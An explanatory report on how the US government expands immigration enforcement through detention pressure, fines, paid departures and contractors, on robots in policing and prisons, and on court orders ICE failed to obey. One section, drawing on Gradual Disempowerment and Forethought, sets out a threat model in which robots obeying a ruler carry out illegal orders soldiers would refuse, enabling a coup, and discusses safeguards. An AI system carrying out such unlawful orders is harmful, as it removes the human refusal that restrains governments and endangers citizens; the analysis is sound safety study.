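The government has also reduced the need for judges' time by getting more people to agree to leave. Under voluntary departure, a person drops the case and goes without a removal order. TRAC estimates that 134,000 people left this way in the 2026 fiscal year, up from 5,400 two years earlier. A judge usually still signs the voluntary departure order but doesn't have to decide a contested case. ICE also uses a form on which detainees waive the hearing.

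Detention helps produce these agreements. Since July 2025, ICE has argued that most people who entered illegally have no right to ask for release on bond, a policy the Supreme Court has agreed to review. Among people without a criminal conviction or an earlier removal order, the share released within 60 days of arrest fell from 35% before the change of administration to 7% afterwards, according to *Report on First Year of Immigration Enforcement Under Second Trump Administration* (2026). The share deported within two months rose from 27% to 57%. Voluntary departures and returns increased 28-fold, according to the Deportation Data Project (2026), which publishes enforcement records.

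The Los Angeles Times reports that some lawyers say their clients agree to leave the country only to get out of detention. When this happens, the government needs less of a judge's time because detention, which requires guards and beds, has pressured the person to agree.

### Fines, lost permits and ankle monitors

The government can also pressure people to leave without detaining them. A person who wilfully ignores a final removal order can owe a civil fine of up to $998 a day. Over five years this comes to about $1.8 million, more than almost anyone fined could pay. In June 2025 the government changed its rules so that officers could send these fines by ordinary post and no longer had to give 30 days' warning. An officer still issues the fine, but nobody has to hand it to the person.

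The government offers to cancel the fine if the person leaves. It can therefore encourage departure by recording a debt, even if it never collects the money. Robodebt was different because the Australian government wanted to collect the debts.

Ending a work permit or a benefit can have a similar effect, as in the invented case of Ana and the real case of immigrants listed as dead. This pressure is strongest on people who registered with the government and took lawful jobs. Someone who has always worked for cash has no permit to lose and might not open a letter from ICE.

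Electronic monitoring replaces some guards. A subsidiary of the prison company GEO Group runs ICE's main monitoring programme, which had about 180,000 people in it in 2025. Participants wear a device or report through a phone app that uses facial recognition. ICE has put the cost at less than $5 a day per person, compared with roughly $150 for detention. Software can detect that someone has left an area or missed a check-in, but an officer has to look for them.

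Monitoring can also make arrests easier because people come to the officers at a known time and place. ICE has arrested people at court hearings and immigration check-ins, as Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council describes in Democracy Now!'s *ICE Detention Expands Dramatically; 70,000 Immigrants Now Jailed, Deaths Increase* (2026). If people learn that appointments lead to arrest, more of them may stop coming, and ICE will have to search for them again.

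### Paying people to leave

In 2025 the US government turned CBP One, the app migrants had used to book border appointments, into CBP Home, which lets people register to leave the country. The government pays for their flight and gives them a bonus, which was $1,000 at first and is now $2,600. People who register become a lower priority for arrest until their departure date, according to Legit.ng's *US Offers Illegal Immigrants $2,600 Cash Bonus to Leave Voluntarily*.

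Axios reports, based on internal data, that the programme had helped about 132,000 people leave by 16 July 2026 and that roughly 70,000 more had signed up. It started slowly because staff had to arrange travel papers and flights. About 24,000 people left in the first six months, or 130 a day, while White House officials wanted thousands a day. Departures increased after a DOGE employee brought the programme's case managers into detention centres to ask who wanted to go home. The case managers now work at 40 sites, and about half of the programme's cases involve detainees.

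The app did not replace arrest or detention for that half, but it shortened their detention and avoided an escorted flight. The other half left without ICE having to detain them. This is the clearest evidence that a record and a payment can sometimes replace a deportation, but it doesn't show how many of those people would otherwise have stayed.

The claimed savings also depend on how many of these people the government would otherwise have deported by force. Homeland Security says a forced removal costs $18,245 and a paid departure costs about $2,500 plus the bonus, for a total of $5,100. If the government would have deported all 132,000 people by force, it saved about $1.7 billion. If it would have deported only half of them, it saved about $530 million, because it also paid for the departures of people it would not have deported.

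Contractors do most of the work in the self-deportation programme. In October 2026 the government hired ResponseAI, a company that also locates people for ICE, to run the programme day to day under a contract worth up to $2.06 billion. The company's staff will contact applicants, book flights, pay the bonuses and enrol detainees, according to *DHS Taps ResponseAI, an ICE Skip-Tracing Contractor, to Run Self-Deportation Contract* (Chapin, Wriston and m., 2026). An AI agent could do much of this, since almost all of it is messages, bookings and payments.

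Mistakes are hard to fix once the person has left. Uno TV's *Antes de aceptar los $2,600 del Gobierno para salir de Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that some people flew home and never received the bonus because their payment card had expired or the money went to someone else's account. Documented, a news site for immigrants in New York, points out that leaving through the app isn't legally a "voluntary departure", so it may not prevent a removal order.

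### Why nobody agrees on the numbers

Official and independent figures differ partly because "deportation" can mean a formal removal, a voluntary departure, or sending someone straight back at the border.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | Deportations by ICE | Fiscal year 2026 | 483,200 |
| TRAC | Formal removals by ICE and border officers | Fiscal year 2026, projected | 316,312 |
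| TRAC | The same, plus voluntary departures and returns | Fiscal year 2026, projected | 481,008 |
| Migration Policy Institute | All deportations, including people turned back at the border | Fiscal year 2026, estimated | About 660,000 |
| Migration Policy Institute | All departures, forced or not | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.3 to 2.4 million |
| Homeland Security | All departures, forced or not | Since January 2025 | More than 3 million |

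ICE says its deportations rose by 78% between 2024 and 2026, while TRAC says removals fell by 29%. Both could be right because they count different things. ICE counts only its own deportations and, according to TRAC, usually includes voluntary departures. TRAC's removal figure excludes voluntary departures but includes cases from the border, where far fewer people now arrive. ICE's total for itself is also slightly higher than TRAC's total for ICE and border officers together, which is harder to explain.

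A border case also takes far less work than an arrest in Chicago. The United States recorded 1.86 million deportations in 2000, but most of the people deported had just crossed from Mexico and went straight back. Deportations that began with an arrest inside the country rose from 8,000 a month in early 2025 to 19,000 in mid-2026, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Deportations During First 18 Months of Trump Administration Reach Highest Level* (2026).

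The count of people who left on their own is much less reliable. In August 2025 Homeland Security claimed 1.6 million voluntary departures. PolitiFact found that the number came from a government survey with a small sample and included people who had died, been deported or gained legal status. Frightened immigrants may also be less willing to answer such a survey. Axios' *Inside Trump's "funny numbers" on mass deportations* (2025) reports that the department said most of the 1.6 million had not used the app but would not say how many had. By May 2026 the department was claiming 2.2 million, according to Fox News.

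Even some supporters of stricter enforcement were unconvinced. One, Ms. Jenks, told the Washington Times (2025) that if the government was not releasing the numbers, they were presumably not good enough. The totals for the paid programme are confusing too. According to Latchem, its former contractor, Salus, published at least eight totals in eight months without saying whether they counted departures or only sign-ups.

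The Migration Policy Institute considers 3 million departures highly unlikely. Subtracting the 980,000 deportations from the institute's own range leaves roughly 300,000 to 1.4 million people who left without being deported. The range is wide because the government does not record most people who leave by land for Mexico. Even an exact count would not show how many left because of a fine, a cancelled permit or the fear of arrest, since some immigrants go home every year for work or family.

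## Could robots arrest, guard and transport people?

Robots already do some of the work of police officers and guards. By late 2026, they were patrolling streets and prison yards and searching buildings. In a Singapore prison trial, robots carried an irritant spray that an officer could release from a control room. No robot is known to have handcuffed someone who resisted, or to have taken a detainee from a cell to an aircraft without human staff.

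| Task | In the field | Only in trials or demonstrations | Not known to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Drones and patrol robots send officers live video | Robots patrol prison yards on set routes | Guarding a prison wing without staff |
| Find | Robots search buildings under remote control | Humanoids inspect a mock blast site | Finding a suspect and arresting him |
| Block | Patrol robots tell trespassers to leave | A heavy robot drives up to officers playing inmates | Holding back a crowd alone |
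| Open doors | Bomb-disposal robots open doors under remote control | Humanoids turn a wheel | Entering a home to make an arrest |
| Restrain | Nothing that holds a person | A robot sprays water at officers playing inmates | Holding someone who resists without injury |
| Search | Remote-controlled robots inspect suspicious bags | Humanoids train for cell searches | Searching a person who resists |
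| Escort | None known | None known | Moving a detainee between cells |
| Feed | Robots carry meals in some restaurants | Robots carry medicines between hospital buildings | Feeding a detention wing without staff |
| Give medical care | Sensors alert staff to a weak pulse | None known in detention | Treating a collapsed detainee |
| Drive | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers | None known with detainees | Moving detainees without guards |
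| Fly | Police drones patrol from the air | Small pilotless aircraft carry passengers on short trips | A deportation flight without crew |

### Patrol robots in prisons

South Korea tried robot guards early. Its justice ministry planned a month-long trial in a Pohang jail from March 2012, at a cost of $864,000 (Los Angeles Times, *South Korean robot prison guards*, 2011). The robots were to patrol the corridors at night and scan the cells for suspicious activity or injured prisoners. If they found trouble, they would alert human guards (Yirka, *Robot guards being tested in South Korea*, 2012). The project's leader, Lee Baik-chul, said "their job is not cracking down on violent prisoners" (The Week, *South Korea's 'humane and friendly' robotic prison guards*).

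Later trials divided the work similarly. In late 2024 the jail in Cobb County, Georgia, began a 90-day test of three wheeled robots, each nearly six feet tall. *A look at a pilot program in Georgia that uses 'jailbots'* (Cruz, 2024) reports that staff supervised the robots remotely and that inmates could talk to staff through them. The sheriff said the robots would tell inmates to stand back 20 or 30 feet, which rules out searching or escorting anyone. A human operator took over for complex tasks, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia jail welcomes state-of-the-art robots to security team*. In April 2026 CNews, a Russian technology site, reported a pilot in two prisons in the Samara region, using a robot that can patrol alone or under an operator's control.

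In September, the Singapore Prison Service (2026) introduced PROTECT, a robot that can use force on an officer's command. It patrols set routes by itself and sends video to a control centre. If inmates fight and ignore an officer's instructions, the officer can remotely activate a very loud acoustic device, a bright light or an irritant spray. The spray reaches five metres and lasts about 20 seconds, until officers arrive, according to The Straits Times' *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons*. At a demonstration, the 510-kilogram machine drove through a plastic chair and sprayed water at two officers pretending to fight.

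PROTECT cannot yet detect a fight or act on one by itself. An engineer told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that the robot's AI only recognises people. The paper reports that the robots would work during yard time in three prisons until January 2027. The prison service has reason to want help, because assaults rose from 54.4 per 10,000 inmates in 2024 to 76.7 in 2025. The robot could let officers stop a fight sooner and with less danger to themselves, but they would still have to separate the inmates, treat anyone hurt and take the inmates back to their cells.

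Machines can also monitor detainees for illness. The jail in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is introducing a wearable device that measures heart rate and blood oxygen and alerts staff, according to the county's *ACJ Partners with 4Sight Labs to Provide OverWatch Technology*. The alerts would help when a detainee collapses unseen.

### Drones, robot dogs and patrol robots on the street

Drones are the most successful police robots. Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending them to emergency calls in 2018, and many other American forces have followed. A drone often arrives before a patrol car, so officers know what to expect. In Singapore, drones have patrolled from eight pods since May 2026 while operators watch from a command centre, according to the Singapore Police Force's *From Frontlines to Frontiers* (2026). A robotic arm in the pod can fit a drone with a thermal camera, a searchlight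 or a loudspeaker.

Four-legged robots can go where it would be dangerous to send an officer. In March 2024, Massachusetts state police steered one through a house in Barnstable where a man had barricaded himself with a rifle. It found him in the basement, and he knocked it over and shot it. Police used tear gas, and officers arrested him.

Wheeled patrol robots have a poor record. Proof News found at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. A robot in a park in Dublin, Ohio, identified no crimes and led to no arrests in almost ten months. One at San Antonio's airport had trouble scanning badges and finding its way around. Knightscope, which supplied most of the robots, has since bought a firm that employs human guards. Most of these robots had little to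 do except watch and talk, so they failed at the easiest tasks in the table.

South Korean police want 300 patrol robots in 2027, although their existing pilots have had problems. They have budgeted 45 billion won ($33.6 million), according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police to push ahead with $33M patrol robot plan*. That is about $112,000 per robot, for roughly one robot per police precinct. One pilot has suffered frequent breakdowns and long repairs. Another was postponed in September after the robot detected flames but sometimes failed to play its spoken warning. The number of officers on public safety duty has fallen from more than 62,000 in 2023 to about 59,900. The police are moving officers into investigations, so the robots may end up doing patrols that officers no longer do, even though officials describe them as support.

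### Why restraining a person is harder than factory work

Humanoid robots can already do useful work in a factory, where engineers control the surroundings. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over about eleven months. Its target was to place more than 99% of the parts correctly, in a work cycle of 84 seconds. These are the company's own numbers, and the robots were handling rigid parts that arrived at a known place, whereas a person being arrested may resist.

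Strength and battery life remain limits too. Unitree's G1, a Chinese humanoid that went on sale in 2024 from $16,000, weighs about 35 kilograms, runs for about two hours and can carry only two or three kilograms in each arm. Boston Dynamics says the version of its Atlas robot introduced in January 2026 can lift 50 kilograms and work for about four hours on one battery. That is enough for many boxes and car parts, but a man who refuses to leave his cell may weigh 80 kilograms and pull in any direction.

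A robot would need judgment as well as strength to restrain people safely. Safety guidance for industrial robots that work alongside people limits the force they may apply to someone's chest to about 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. Holding down a struggling adult can take much more force, and the safe amount depends on where the robot is pressing and whether the person can breathe. The robot would have to detect within seconds when someone has stopped resisting because they are suffocating. It would also have to tell resistance from panic or an epileptic seizure.

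When something goes wrong, a factory robot can usually stop until a worker fixes the problem. A robot holding a person cannot always stop safely. He may die if it freezes with an arm across his neck, or fall if it lets go at the top of a staircase. The robot also has to keep its balance while he pushes it.

Even a robot that rarely fails would need people nearby. Suppose a detention centre moves detainees 2,000 times a day, to meals, showers, visits and the doctor, and robots handle 99% of these trips without help. Staff would still have to handle the other 20 trips a day, probably including most of those in which somebody resists. Every shift would therefore need guards who had kept up their skills.

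Driverless vehicles are closer to being useful for detention. They already carry passengers through ordinary traffic in several American cities, so driving is no longer the main obstacle to an unstaffed prison van. But someone would still have to put an unwilling detainee in the van, fasten his seat belt, and decide what to do if he started to choke on the motorway.

### How fast could the number of robots grow?

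Some forecasts expect enormous growth in humanoid production. They cover robots for every purpose, mainly in factories and warehouses, and rest on different assumptions.

| Forecast | Number or date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2024 | 1.4 million humanoids shipped in 2035 | Parts keep getting cheaper and AI improves |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | About a billion in use by 2050 | Slow adoption until the mid-2030s, then much faster |
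| Benjamin Todd, 2025 | Running costs fall from $18 an hour to less than $1 | Factories produce robots on a far larger scale |
| Singapore's government, 2025 | Humanoids work autonomously from 2029 | Robots first work under remote control, and the AI becomes reliable |

Forethought cites Todd's figures, which he calls a rough estimate, and adds that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. A prison could not use a robot that was unable to restrain prisoners, even if it cost only $1 an hour.

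If factories made 20,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would be making more than a million a year after six years. If output doubled every two years, reaching that level would take twelve years. Faster growth would probably require car makers to convert existing factories, and the workers there could resist. Hyundai, which controls Boston Dynamics, has already faced rolling strikes at its Korean plants over its plans for humanoids, 404 Media reports.

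Singapore has delayed its plan to deploy humanoid robots. In May 2025 the government hoped to deploy them as soon as mid-2027, initially under remote control (Sun, 2025, *Home Team Humanoid Robots to be Deployed by Mid-2027*). By September 2026 the target was 2028 (Sun, 2026, *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*). The government has committed S$100 million to a centre where robots practise in replicas of a chemical plant, a blast site and a prison cell, since cell searches are among the planned uses. The minister in charge, Edwin Tong, said the robots would support officers and not replace them.

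The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 2025 that humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well by watching videos, because videos do not capture the sense of touch that people rely on. He also advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot in case it falls. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI can perform "miserably" outside the situations in its training data, and that she did not expect security robots, which have a long history of problems, to improve soon. Both could prove too pessimistic, since AI for other tasks has improved faster than many experts expected, although a better language model does not give a robot stronger arms or a longer battery life.

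### A detention centre with fewer guards

A government can reduce the number of guards long before robots can restrain anyone. Suppose a centre holds 1,000 people and has one guard on duty for every 20. It has 50 posts to fill, which takes 210 employees at the earlier figure of 4.2 per post. The centre then installs more cameras and patrol robots, so one operator can watch an area that used to need six guards. Later it buys robots that can accompany detainees who walk willingly.

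| Posts on duty at any moment | Guards only | Remote operators and patrol robots | Robots also escort willing detainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching cells and yards | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Escorting and searching | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Breaking up fights and restraining people | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Maintaining robots | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total posts | 50 | 27 | 20 |
| Employees needed | 210 | About 113 | 84 |

The numbers are invented and exclude cooks and nurses. Judging by them, most of the staff reduction would come from automating the watching, which machines already do fairly well. The centre would still need 84 people, but 126 fewer would have to agree to work there.

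The robots change how easily staff could resist an unlawful order. If only 100 of the original 210 guards were willing to keep working, the centre could not fill its posts without the robots, but with them it would have more than enough staff. If the local operators refused to watch the video, a government could also send it to a control room in another city. But the remaining staff would be harder to do without. The eight restraint posts take about 34 employees, and if they all left at once, the robots could not take over their work.

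### Rules for robots that use force

In July 2016, Dallas police used a robot to kill Micah Johnson, a gunman who had shot dead five officers and was holding out in a college building. After negotiations failed, police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards him and detonated them. A grand jury declined to charge the officers. People made every decision and the robot needed no AI, but it let officers kill Johnson without coming within range of his gun.

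American law has few rules specifically for robots that arrest, guard or transport people. The Constitution requires police to use only reasonable force, whatever tool an officer uses. A California law passed in 2021 requires local politicians to approve a police department's policy on military equipment. Under that law, San Francisco's board of supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme situations, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, but the ban does not cover less lethal weapons. The Pentagon's policy requiring appropriate human judgment over autonomous weapons does not apply to police.

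When Cobb County's trial of jail robots began, Neal Parsons, a Justice Department researcher, said that no federal or state law regulated AI in jails. The manufacturer stored the data the robots collected, and a prisoners' rights lawyer asked what limits applied to its use.

Singapore's rules for PROTECT require an officer to activate the spray. According to the Singapore Police Force's *SPF Unveils Enhanced Tactical Vehicles* (2026), a riot vehicle with a remotely operated acoustic device and a pair of launchers for non-lethal grenades entered service in March 2026. The police say that a safe distance reduces injuries to officers, bystanders and the people they are trying to control. That is plausible, since a frightened officer may use more force than he needs. But an operator who sees only video may not notice that an inmate cannot comply because he is hurt.

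In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robot manufacturers promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or support others in doing so. The pledge is voluntary and does not cover companies that design robots to carry weapons.

### Would rulers still need police and soldiers?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that depending on human police and soldiers restrains governments in two ways. A government that badly mistreats its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, risks being overthrown or left undefended. Officers and soldiers can also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both restraints, and it would make protest less effective if AI could predict unrest and stop it early.

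Forethought describes how AI far more advanced than today's might make a coup possible without anyone planning one. During a crisis, an army buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused. A ruler would not need to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

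The main objection is that robots also depend on people. Somebody has to build them, repair them, charge them, supply their parts and update their software, and any of these people might refuse. Some police robots, for example, broke down often or needed a remote operator. New York's police ended their lease of a Boston Dynamics robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry. The US communications regulator also recently banned imports of foreign-made mobile robots, which could leave American police with fewer suppliers.

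However, these people have less chance to refuse than a soldier facing a crowd. A mechanic who repairs a robot may not know what it will do months later. Engineers could program robots to refuse unlawful orders, but a government could look for another supplier or demand control of the software. Forethought's scenario assumes that AI could eventually do the engineers' work as well.

The ruler's remaining dependence on people also matters more the longer he needs the robots. A coup may be over in days, so a stock of charged, working machines might be enough even if every factory worker went on strike. Guarding tens of thousands of detainees goes on for years, during which batteries wear out, parts fail and software needs fixing. Robots may therefore replace the soldiers needed for a short operation sooner than they replace the guards and technicians needed for long-term detention.

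Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI systems from several suppliers and that no single person control enough of them to stage a coup. A police force could apply the same idea by requiring officers from two separate organisations to give approval before a robot uses force. An officer might then still refuse, though a government determined to remove this safeguard could try to replace the second organisation's staff.

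## What can a court order stop or undo in each kind of function?

Judges are a check on a government, as are officials who refuse to carry out orders. But a judge has to order other people to unlock a cell or log in to a payment system, so the effect of her order depends on who must obey it and what they have to do.

### Who has to obey an injunction

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, quoted in full in the Eleventh Circuit's *ADT LLC v. Northstar Alarm Services, LLC*, an injunction binds only people who have actual notice of it and who are parties, the parties' "officers, agents, servants, employees, and attorneys", or others "in active concert or participation" with them.

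Software is not on this list. The rule's "agents" are people and companies that act for a party, not AI agents, and nobody can fine or jail a program. To stop an AI agent from ending benefits, a judge has to order the officials who run it to stop it. Those officials then have to find out which setting to change and who can change it. That may take time, since in Akshar Patel's case the government's lawyer did not know who had terminated his student record.

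An agency probably cannot avoid an injunction by having a contractor run the system. LexPlug's *Arista Records, LLC v. Tkach* describes a 2015 case about copies of the music service Grooveshark. A federal court in New York ruled that a company providing internet services to someone under an injunction must also obey it if the company knows about the order and directly helps to violate it, even if its services are automated.

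An injunction against a government agency does not bind everyone affected by the agency's actions. A Texas court blocked a Labor Department rule on overtime, and later held a worker named Alvarez and her lawyers in contempt for relying on the rule. The Fifth Circuit reversed the contempt ruling because Alvarez had not acted together with the department and the department had not represented her interests. For the same reason, an injunction against the Social Security Administration does not by itself require a bank to reopen an account it closed because of a false death record, and an injunction against the US government does not bind El Salvador.

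### Stopping, restoring and bringing back

An agency can often obey an order to stop by taking no further action. To restore a record, it needs a reliable copy of the earlier entry and an employee with access to the record. To make a payment, it needs a certifying officer and an open account. Since the Supreme Court's 2025 rulings on grants, payment may also require a second lawsuit in a different court. An agency can rehire someone only if the job still exists and the person still wants it.

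To release a detainee, staff have to let him out and officers have to not rearrest him as he leaves. Bringing someone back from abroad takes travel papers, a seat on a plane and permission to enter the United States. If he is in a foreign prison, that country's government must also agree.

### Orders to return people who have been deported

Kilmar Abrego Garcia fled gang violence in El Salvador at 16. In 2019 an American immigration judge barred the government from deporting him there because he would probably face persecution (Balls & Strikes, *The Trump Justice Department Is Way Too Comfortable Violating Court Orders*, 2026). On 15 March 2025 the government flew him to a Salvadoran prison anyway. An ICE official told the court that Abrego Garcia had been an alternate on the passenger list and moved up when others dropped out. The list did not show that he must not be deported.

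Judge Paula Xinis in Maryland ordered the government to return Abrego Garcia from El Salvador on 4 April. Six days later the Supreme Court agreed that the government had to "facilitate" his release from prison there, but told Xinis to clarify the rest of her order with regard for the US president's authority over foreign affairs. The government argued that it only had to remove obstacles on its own side. El Salvador's president said he would not send Abrego Garcia back, but he returned on 6 June, 63 days after Xinis's order, when the Justice Department brought him to Tennessee to face charges of smuggling migrants.

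A Guatemalan man known in court as O.C.G. came back sooner. The government had sent him to Mexico without giving him a proper chance to explain why he feared going there, and Mexico sent him on to Guatemala. A judge in Boston ordered his return on 23 May 2025, and he landed in the United States on 4 June. He was in hiding rather than in prison, so the American government did not need anyone to release him.

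On the day of Abrego Garcia's flight, Judge James Boasberg in Washington ordered the government to turn back planes carrying Venezuelans to the same prison. Two were already in the air and did not turn back. The men stayed in the prison until July, when El Salvador sent them to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange. Boasberg planned to identify the people whose "specific act or omission" had caused the violation, and to appoint a private prosecutor if the government would not prosecute them, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. An appeals panel set that ruling aside in August 2025, but the dispute continued.

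Officials can also break an order without meaning to. In November 2025 a judge barred the removal of Any Lucía López Belloza, a college student whom officers had arrested at Boston's airport. ICE flew her to Honduras the next day. An officer later admitted that he had not told his colleagues in Texas to cancel the removal, because he thought the order no longer applied once she had left Massachusetts. A booking system that blocked seats for anyone whose removal a court had barred could have prevented her removal, and perhaps Abrego Garcia's, if someone had entered the order and no one could override it.

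### Release orders that ICE did not follow

Detainees usually challenge their detention by filing a habeas corpus petition, asking a judge to decide whether the government may lawfully hold them. They filed more than 97,000 between January 2025 and late November 2026, according to a Justice Department memo described in CBS News' *Inundated by thousands of ICE detainee lawsuits* (2026). They had usually filed a few hundred a year. Attorney General Todd Blanche called many of the petitions frivolous but ordered lawyers from other divisions, including antitrust, to help answer them.

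How long a detainee waits for a ruling depends heavily on where the case is heard. ProPublica's *These Judges Take Months to Decide If Immigrants Have Been Unlawfully Detained* found that half of the resolved cases in Mississippi had taken 92 days or more. Courts in California and Florida usually took only weeks. Some detainees asked to be deported rather than wait.

Some people who won in court were still not released on time. Juan Tobay Robles, an Ecuadorian, filed his petition in Minnesota on 8 January 2026. The government missed the deadline to answer, so Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz gave it seven days to hold a bond hearing or release him, and it did neither. Schiltz then ordered ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, to appear in person, but offered to cancel the hearing if ICE released Tobay Robles first, which it did.

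On 28 January Schiltz published a list of 96 orders that he said ICE had violated in 74 cases. He expected the list to contain mistakes but thought it was probably a substantial undercount, according to FOX 9's *ICE violated at least 96 court orders in January*. The US attorney for Minnesota, Daniel Rosen, replied that the list was "far beyond the pale of accuracy". He based this on the first 12 cases, which he called a "statistically strong sample". One was a duplicate, and he found that ICE had released the person on time in eight of the other 11.

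The judges rechecked every case, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Tobay Robles v. Noem Supplemental Order* (2026) gives the corrected total as 97 violated orders in 66 cases. Schiltz added 113 violated orders from another 77 cases, and most of those violations came after his January list. He blamed the administration for sending 3,000 agents to Minnesota without preparing for the hundreds of lawsuits that were bound to follow. Government lawyers had too few resources to keep up, and many had resigned. These shortages may explain late paperwork, but they are a weaker explanation for moving someone out of the state after a judge has forbidden it.

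Judges and officials in New Jersey also disagreed about the number of violated orders. The Justice Department admitted to more than 50 violations in about ten weeks, across 547 cases, according to the ABA Journal's *DOJ admits to violating dozens of immigration-related court orders in this state*. They included 17 transfers out of the state, 12 late bond hearings, three late releases and one deportation to Peru. Judge Zahid Quraishi counted 72 violated orders. He had told the government to give Diana Cartagena Hueso a bond hearing and keep her in New Jersey, but it moved her between Oklahoma and Texas, so he ordered her immediate release, according to Law & Crime's *'Objectively appalling'*.

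Pompilio and Wittes (2026), in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, compiled the first broad national count. A case can appear in more than one row:

| What the government did despite an order | Cases |
|---|---|
| Failed to file a document, or filed it late | 143 |
| Released the detainee late | 110 |
| Added conditions such as an ankle monitor | 50 |
| Moved the detainee out of the district | 49 |
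| Kept the detainee's property | 49 |
| Failed to bring the detainee back to the district | 36 |
| Failed to hold a bond hearing | 30 |
| Deported the detainee | 8 |

Some of these entries may be less serious than they look. Pompilio explains in *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* that the count treats a release as late if the government never confirmed it and nothing else shows when it happened. Others are clear, such as a Minnesota case in which the judge barred a transfer at 10:06 a.m. and ICE moved the man out of the state at 2:10 p.m.

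About two thirds of the 300 cases came from Minnesota. *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026) counts 1,537 petitions in Minnesota and 6,546 in the Eastern District of California. By those counts, the government broke an order in at least 13% of cases in Minnesota (199) and about 0.2% in the Eastern District of California (10). ICE may really have behaved much worse in Minnesota, but violations there were also easier to find because the judges published lists.

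In almost all of the 300 cases, judges eventually got the government to comply, usually by threatening contempt or daily fines. They rarely found anyone in contempt, and most of the people responsible were never named.

### Release followed by another arrest

ICE found a way to release a detainee without letting him go free. Ramon Quintero Alvarez, who had lived in the United States for more than thirty years, won his release in Colorado on 27 October 2026. He collected his belongings and walked through the lobby of the detention centre, and officers arrested him outside.

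Nichole Black, an ICE official, testified that her superiors had told her to rearrest people with "some type of criminality". She believed that letting Quintero Alvarez outside for a moment satisfied the court order. Outdated information also contributed to his rearrest. Black had relied on a record that he faced criminal charges, but prosecutors had dropped them in April, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Finds ICE in Contempt After Officers Rearrest Man* (2026).

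The Department of Homeland Security defended the practice, saying that a release order does not "immunize the alien from immigration enforcement for all time" (CBS News' *Judge orders ICE field office director to answer questions over re-arrests* (2026)). That is true, since a person's circumstances can change and give ICE a new legal ground to detain him, but nothing had changed between the release in the lobby and the re-arrest on the pavement.

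Judge Charlotte Sweeney held Black and the government in contempt on 18 November and cited 18 such rearrests in Colorado. KUNC's *ICE ‘made a mockery of court orders’ in Colorado, federal judge says* (2026) reports that she imposed no fine because Black's superior had sworn that the practice had stopped. The Guardian has identified at least 20 people nationwide whom ICE detained again after they won their release, according to IBTimes UK's *ICE Re-Arrests Freed Migrants in Trump's Crackdown*. The true number must be higher, because the same report mentions seven in Minnesota, and those plus Sweeney's 18 make 25.

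### How a judge finds out whether anyone obeyed

A lawyer can phone a client to find out whether he has been released from custody. Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether every officer has received an order or whether an agency has deleted a file.

Judge Michael Farbiarz in New Jersey found that ICE was violating about three no-transfer orders every two weeks. The government called one of these transfers inadvertent. In March 2026 he began requiring senior officials to swear, for each new order, that they had received it and passed it on to the right people with written legal advice, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. That would make it hard for ICE to blame a later transfer on an order that never reached the right people. In Baltimore, a judge ordered ICE to supply data on medical care and on how many people it was holding in each cell (Law360's *Judge Orders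 ICE Reports After Hold Room Violations*).

Just Security recommends calling senior officials to testify and publishing counts of violations, as Schiltz did. Software can help with the counting. Pompilio and Wittes used the AI model Claude to write programs that searched court records across the country, and then people read each case the programs found. This method can only find violations that somebody has reported to a court. In New Jersey, some became known only when the government admitted them.

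### What happens when one setting affects millions

Each habeas petition normally helps one person. Before June 2025, a judge who found a whole policy unlawful could often block it for everyone. The U.S. Supreme Court largely ended that in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), a case about President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. The Court held by six votes to three that universal injunctions, which protect people who have not sued, probably exceed the power Congress gave to judges. An injunction may go no further than necessary to give each plaintiff complete relief. The Court did not decide whether the citizenship order was lawful.

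The law firm Ogletree Deakins quotes the Court's example of a pregnant woman who sues. If a judge stops the government from applying the order to her child, she has complete relief, and protecting other women's children would add nothing to it.

Suppose an agency changes one setting in its software and cuts two million people's housing benefit by $50 a month. Forty of them sue and win. Under an injunction limited to those forty, the agency has to pay them a total of $2,000 a month and can keep withholding almost $100 million a month from everyone else. It can comply by adding forty names to an exemption list. In an agency run on paper, managers would have had to tell hundreds of offices to treat forty people differently, and they might have found it easier to drop the policy.

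The Court accepted that an order for one person sometimes has to help others. It gave the example of a neighbour who plays loud music at night. A judge can only order her to turn it down, which helps everyone on the street. If the agency's software could not exempt individuals, the forty plaintiffs could argue that the agency had to restore the old setting for all two million people. An agency that expects lawsuits therefore has an incentive to build an exemption list into its software.

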